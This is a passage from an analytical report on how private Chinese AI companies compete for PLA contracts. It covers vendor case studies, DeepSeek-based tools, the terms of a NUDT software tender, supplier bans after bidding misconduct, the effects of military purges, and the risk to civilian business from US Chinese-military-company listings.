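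State-owned firms probably have a larger share of unpublished contracts than of published ones. McFaul and colleagues note that, historically, only state-owned defence groups could compete for most major weapons contracts, and the largest AI projects are likely to be classified. However, private companies can obtain secrecy qualifications, so they probably make some classified sales.

### Four kinds of success

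iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, more than any other nontraditional vendor. It belonged to iFlytek, a speech recognition and translation company, until 2021. iFlytek then reportedly sold its shares, but the new owners included iFlytek executives. The US government had put iFlytek on its Entity List, which restricts access to American technology, in 2019. iFlytek Digital's military contracts include a speech processing and translation system and a decision-support system, much like two of the products of the hypothetical company in the earlier sections. Its success came from selling the military versions of a technology that already had a large civilian market.

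PIESAT (航天宏图) works more closely with the state defence industry. It specialises in satellites and satellite data analysis, is listed on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies, and has partnerships with CETC and CASC. One of its contracts, for a big data and AI system, was worth $572,622, more than three times the average for a nontraditional vendor. Another, worth $222,111, was for a virtual training system for drones. These contracts show that a nontraditional vendor can win larger software projects, although PIESAT's stock market listing and state partners make it an atypical newcomer.

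JOUAV, a drone maker in Chengdu, won 12 contracts, mostly for drones and related technology. It is also listed on the STAR Market and reports customers in 40 countries. Defense One (2025) describes its vertical take-off drones and its AI software for combining data from thermal sensors, and suggests that a civilian crew on a fishing boat could use them to find ships at night. Military-civil fusion was meant to attract suppliers like JOUAV because they can sell the military much the same products they sell to other customers.

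Sichuan Tengden won only six AI-related contracts, but it has gone further than the other private suppliers in selling weapons. It sold the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a non-state-owned company supplying the PLA with a complete military system. It is unclear whether the sale was among the six contracts.

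Tengden had unusual advantages. Its founder had been a deputy director at the Chengdu aircraft design institute of AVIC, the state-owned aviation group, where he helped design two fighter jets. After he started the company in 2016, it received large investments from the governments of Fujian and Guangxi. Tengden shows that a firm without reported state ownership can sell a whole weapon system, but its success is weak evidence about the chances of a software start-up with no defence connections.

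### Contracts for DeepSeek-based tools

Private firms also did well when the PLA began buying tools based on the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. They won most of these contracts in 2025, according to *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a paper by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. Dozens of procurement documents over six months specified DeepSeek-based tools. The paper gives neither the number nor the total value of the contracts private firms won, so the finding cannot be compared directly with CSET's figures.

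The contract winners build products on DeepSeek's models or supply the computers to run them. Their contracts are not evidence that DeepSeek itself sells to the PLA. Parts of DeepSeek's technology are open-source, so other firms can adapt it, and a company with military credentials but no leading model of its own can compete for this work. For such a company, being able to install a model securely on approved hardware may matter more than being able to train one.

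The Jamestown Foundation's main example is Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that won one of the largest contracts but has also faced a PLA purchasing ban. It sells AI computers with Huawei chips and is eligible for classified work. Its defence contracts with the PLA and buyers such as CASC are worth tens of millions of yuan. At the exchange rates of the time, ten million yuan was about $1.4 million, or eight times the average vendor's contract in CSET's data.

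The Jamestown Foundation suggests that private firms did well because they adapt to new technology faster than state-owned enterprises. This is plausible, since the PLA was asking for these tools within months after DeepSeek became prominent. The foundation also infers from 100 Trust's contracts that traditional suppliers could not meet the demand for AI hardware. This is less convincing, because 100 Trust might have offered a lower price or a more suitable product.

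CSET's later study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, covering areas such as command, intelligence and targeting. These requests show what the PLA wanted to buy, but not which companies won the work or whether the PLA bought anything.

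## What still keeps qualified firms from winning work

A private firm with the right credentials can compete for many of the PLA's smaller AI contracts, but it is still unlikely to win a major weapons programme. The state-owned defence groups hold most of that work. Even for smaller contracts, buyers often set conditions on a supplier's age, staff and finances that a young company cannot meet.

### The hold of the state-owned defence groups

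In the mid-2010s, China's defence industry had six sectors, each closed to outsiders and dominated by a few state-owned groups, as Cheung explains in *Keeping Up with the Jundui* (2019). The PLA usually gave these groups weapons contracts without competition (sole-source purchasing). It held competitive tenders only for non-combat equipment such as logistics supplies. In 1999, the government had split the groups in two to create rivals, but the halves worked in different areas and rarely competed. The two aviation groups merged again in 2008 and the two nuclear groups in 2018.

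The PLA's way of paying also suited the established groups. The PLA paid a contractor's costs plus 5% profit, so a contractor that found a cheaper method earned less. Contracts for complex weapons could be as short as one or two pages and were vague about quality, price and deadlines. A state group that had dealt with the PLA for decades could probably handle these vague terms more easily than a newcomer. The groups also had far more capital. Between 2010 and mid-2016, they raised about 419 billion yuan from shares and bonds, by Cheung's count.

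Some of these barriers have changed. New regulations in 2024 covered competitive bidding for military equipment, according to SecurityWeek's *China's Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans*. State groups also lose public competitions for AI contracts. In the contract data collected by McFaul and colleagues, CETC made 155 bids and won 90 contracts, although some of its institutes may have lost to one another. Tengden's sale of a combat drone to the Rocket Force shows that a firm outside the state groups can now supply a complete weapon system.

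McFaul and colleagues conclude that the state groups are still shielded from competition, especially for major weapons. Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons systems among more than 9,000 public AI-related requests from the PLA. The groups also win some of the largest software contracts. A CETC institute in Nanjing, which calls itself China's first research institute for command automation, won a $5.1 million contract for a big data system. PIESAT's contract for a big data and AI system was worth about one-ninth as much.

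A successful public contract can lead to invitation-only or sole-source work, so when buyers do not advertise a contract, they probably think first of the organisations that have already won the most AI contracts. Eleven of the top 15 were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties.

### Working for a state group

A private firm can avoid competing with the state groups by selling to them, and can get its software into a weapon without winning the weapons contract. In CSET's 2020 records, CASC alone placed almost a quarter of the AI orders. A Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times in 2025 described how Landship Information Technology, whose ownership is unclear, integrates AI systems into military vehicles, including some made by NORINCO.

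The disadvantage of supplying a state group is that the group controls the relationship with the PLA. It decides what to buy, and it may be able to make the product itself. CETC, for example, has hundreds of commercial subsidiaries as well as its research institutes, so a small supplier of radar software could end up competing with its own customer. Payment may also be a problem. Military representatives now check whether equipment contractors pay their main suppliers, which suggests that some have not.

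PLA award notices name the winning bidder but usually not its subcontractors. Private firms may therefore do more of the PLA's AI work than their share of the contracts suggests. But a firm that works as a subcontractor builds up little public record of its own to show the next buyer, and some tenders ban subcontracting.

### A university software tender

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) banned subcontracting in a 2025 tender for an upgraded admissions system and related software. Much of this sounds like ordinary office software, but bidders needed either a weapons secrecy qualification of at least Level 2 or a Grade B qualification to build classified information systems. A private company also had to be at least three years old and free of foreign control, unless the domestic market had no substitute for its product. The notice set no minimum age for state-owned enterprises.

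The budget was tight. The university fixed the direct costs, mainly wages, at 3.13 million yuan for at least 164 person-months of work. That is about 19,000 yuan per person-month, including social insurance, office costs and travel, and was probably too little to pay for experienced AI researchers. Bidders could compete on price only by lowering their management fee, which was capped at 430,000 yuan. The fee had to cover tax, insurance, medical checks and profit, and the university could cut any profit above the military's limit. Tax at 6% could take about 200,000 yuan, leaving roughly 6% of the contract's value for the rest.

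The supplier also had to wait for its money. The university would pay 20% after accepting the plan, 40% after a midpoint review and 40% at the end. Each payment could take up to 30 working days after the university's internal approval, for which the notice set no deadline. If costs were spread evenly over the work, a firm that bid the maximum would be about 850,000 yuan out of pocket just before the second payment and 1 million yuan before the last. The supplier also had to provide a bank guarantee for 10% of the contract. It had to meet the staffing deadlines even if payment was late or approval was slow, and bidders had to allow for complex military approvals in their price.

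In practice, the university was hiring a team more than buying a product. It would vet the developers politically, interview them, assign their daily tasks and help set their pay. They had to work in Changsha on the university's development system and could do nothing else for their employer until the project was finished. The university could also add to or change some technical requirements during the project.

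Not every condition would hurt a small AI firm:

| Condition | Likely effect on a small AI firm |
|---|---|
| Software must run on Chinese hardware and software | Helps a firm that already builds for Huawei chips; expensive for one that relies on Nvidia |
| All systems must be custom-built | Helps a firm that adapts quickly; hurts one that wants to sell the same product many times |
| The university owns all source code and intellectual property | Hurts: the firm cannot freely reuse its work, and may not want to include its best code |
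| Coding standards come only after a secrecy agreement | Hurts: the firm must set a price before it knows all the details |
| At least five support staff with recognised technical titles | Hurts: a start-up may not employ that many |
| Fixed budget for direct costs | Helps: a larger rival cannot win by offering cheaper labour |
| No warranty period | Helps: the firm can move its staff to other work sooner |

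A second NUDT notice from 2025, for a teaching platform and a data analysis system, sets the same conditions on domestic systems, custom work, source code and secrecy. Neither notice shows how the PLA buys its most advanced AI, but a company that sells data analysis tools would plausibly face similar terms.

Paperwork can also disqualify a bid. NUDT's January 2025 instructions for electronic bidding require three discs with different versions of the bid. The bid is invalid if the encrypted file will not load or a price appears in the wrong document. The firm's representative must also bring proof that the bidder itself has paid the representative's social insurance for three consecutive months. A start-up may have to take an engineer off other work to handle these requirements, whereas a large contractor may have a department for them.

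The PLA's preference for domestic hardware has exceptions. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for advanced chips designed by Nvidia and AMD, so a firm without Huawei-based products may still find buyers if it can get those chips. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation told Reuters that in 2025 the PLA used more contractors that claimed to rely only on Chinese hardware, but Reuters could not confirm this.

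### Short deadlines and prototypes

Many PLA buyers want results much faster than the university's two years. Most of the requests that Probasco and colleagues examined had fairly small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months. They think many were for prototypes or trial purchases, and that the PLA used public requests partly to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry. Such requests should suit a small firm with a working product, because it can start adapting that product before a larger rival has organised a team.

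A firm has to start preparing before a suitable request appears. If a buyer wants a prototype in four months and requires a secrecy qualification, the firm needs to have the qualification already. Many requests also require at least three years of operation, which Probasco and colleagues say excludes potentially innovative newcomers. They contrast this with American and NATO programmes set up to work with start-ups.

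It is also unclear how often a prototype leads to a larger order. A start-up could deliver a successful prototype and then have to keep its specialists on the payroll for months while the buyer decides. A series of small trials may earn such a firm less money than one steady civilian customer would.

### The ban on 100 Trust

Shanxi 100 Trust had overcome most of these obstacles. It was eligible for classified work and had large AI hardware contracts. The company has 266 employees and is based in Taiyuan. According to the Jamestown Foundation, it is the only wholly private firm in a national programme to replace foreign information technology. The company says Xi Jinping has reviewed its products three times.

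On 8 February 2026, the PLA's purchasing website published a penalty notice from the Cyberspace Force, the branch responsible for cyber operations. The force found that 100 Trust had submitted false materials in a bid and banned the company from procurement across all the services for one year. Charles Sun reports in *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (2026) that the penalty also covered the company's legal representative and the agent who handled the bid. It is unclear which contract the bid was for or what was false.

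Sun argues that the speed that helps small private firms win contracts also tempts them to exaggerate what they can do. That may be true of 100 Trust, but forged staff records, for example, would be weak evidence about its technology. The PLA has also penalised state-owned companies and leading defence universities, so misconduct is not limited to private firms. The case is better evidence that a supplier can suddenly lose its access despite having clearance, political approval and a record of large contracts.

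### How supplier bans work

*Zero Tolerance in Military Hospital Procurement* (Li, Chen and Wu, 2026) was written for the drug industry, but the rules it describes apply to all suppliers of goods, engineering and services to the military. Penalties range from a written warning to a lifetime ban. A ban covers the whole company, whatever product was involved, and extends to other firms that its legal representative or controlling individual shareholder owns or manages. A founder therefore can't easily escape a ban by starting a new company. In one case, a ban still applied to a legal representative six years after the company had dissolved.

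A supplier has seven working days to defend itself after the military notifies it, and 30 days to ask for reconsideration after a decision. It has no clear way to challenge a ban in court. To return after a ban of less than three years, the company must apply and pay an integrity bond of between 100,000 and 2 million yuan. If it does not pay within six months, the ban becomes permanent. The smallest bond is not a large sum for most companies, but a year without military sales could put a start-up with few other customers out of business.

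Judging by their title, these rules cover goods, engineering and services, which the PLA buys separately from equipment. It is unclear whether a banned company can still sell equipment to the PLA or supply a state-owned defence group.

Several leading AI suppliers have faced similar penalties:

- **PIESAT**, one of the top nontraditional vendors in CSET's data, lost its access to goods, engineering and services purchasing across the PLA on 6 July 2024. The company's announcement says that the Army suspected a violation in a tender for portable drones. PIESAT planned to appeal, and its existing contracts continued. It is unclear how the case ended.
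- **Kylinsec**, a software company, received a one-year ban from January 2024 for colluding with other bidders on a cloud desktop project, as Moomoo reports. The buyer was NUDT, the university whose software tender is described above.
- **Geovis**, also called Zhongke Xingtu, said that it was appealing against a suspension that began on 28 May 2025 (GMT8 Press' *China Aerospace StarMap responds to the suspension of relevant qualifications* (2025)).
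- **Beijing Institute of Technology**, one of the 15 largest AI suppliers in CSET's data, received a permanent ban over allegations of bid manipulation and improper benefits, according to NTD's *China’s Military Blacklists Elite Defense Universities*. NTD is strongly critical of the Chinese government, but it cites notices on the PLA's purchasing website.

It is unclear whether the PLA has ever suspended iFlytek Digital or JOUAV, the other two leading nontraditional vendors.

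A suspension can be lifted on appeal or followed by a longer ban. Aerospace Chenguang, an equipment manufacturer, lost its access on 29 May 2025 and regained it on 2 July after an appeal, though it received a written warning. SecurityWeek reports that TopSec, a cybersecurity company, received a three-year suspension for collusive bidding in 2024 and a lifetime ban in January 2026. Natto Thoughts, the research group behind that report, found at least 21 penalties against cybersecurity suppliers between 2021 and 2026. It attributes them to bidding misconduct, not faulty products, and thinks the PLA still depends heavily on these companies.

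Enforcement is becoming stricter in at least the healthcare industry. Li and colleagues counted 35 penalties against healthcare suppliers in 2025, more than three times the total for the previous three years, and another 18 in early 2026. There is no similar count for AI suppliers, so their risk of a ban is hard to estimate.

### Do the purges help private firms?

The PLA has removed more than 100 senior officers in recent purges, many of them over corruption in purchasing, according to a database that Sun cites from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Sun argues that the purges have helped private firms by breaking up the networks of officials and suppliers on which established contractors relied, while China's leaders kept pressing for military AI. Companies that compete on speed and technical skill should therefore gain.

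This is plausible for small software contracts. The PLA's AI purchasing kept growing in 2024 despite the purges. But private firms already made up most of the AI suppliers that CSET found in 2020, before the purge of the Rocket Force began. The later success of firms such as 100 Trust could continue that trend or reflect the arrival of DeepSeek's models.

The purges could also hurt private firms by delaying decisions. Officials have to approve purchases, accept the work and release the money, and a new official who has just seen a predecessor arrested may ask for more documents or choose a familiar state-owned supplier. Under terms like NUDT's, the supplier bears the cost of slow approvals, and a state-owned group can wait for its money much more easily than a company with 50 employees.

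There are no public figures on how long the PLA takes to approve or pay for AI work, so neither effect can be measured. Sun's argument is strongest for quick, inexpensive projects that few people need to approve. The delays seem more likely to matter for larger programmes, where private firms were already at a disadvantage.

### The risk to civilian business

Military work can also threaten a company's business abroad. On 8 June 2026, the US Department of Defense added 65 entities to its list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Asia Times reports that the new list names 188 firms, including Alibaba, Baidu and the electric car maker BYD.

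The list's main legal effect is on defence contracts, and listed companies can still do ordinary business in the United States. From 30 June 2026 the Department could no longer sign or renew contracts with them, and from 30 June 2027 the ban extends to products it buys from them indirectly, as the data company Sayari explains. A listing also signals risk to investors and may lead to further restrictions. It can affect American companies too. Two weeks later, China announced measures against 56 US entities, which Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) describes as a likely response.

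A company with foreign customers and shareholders therefore has a reason to avoid the PLA, but there is no direct evidence that any Chinese AI firm has turned down PLA work for fear of a US listing. Alibaba denied that it helps the Chinese military, but that does not show it refused contracts. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen model. That difference reflects the buyers' preferences and is little evidence of whether Alibaba wanted the work.

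Evidence from other companies is mixed. iFlytek reportedly sold iFlytek Digital two years after coming under US restrictions, possibly to separate its civilian and military businesses. JOUAV, however, sells drones both abroad and to the PLA. A small supplier with no foreign business may lose very little by being put on the US list. A large company cannot be sure of staying off the list by refusing PLA contracts, because the Department also lists companies for their ties to civilian government bodies involved in military-civil fusion.
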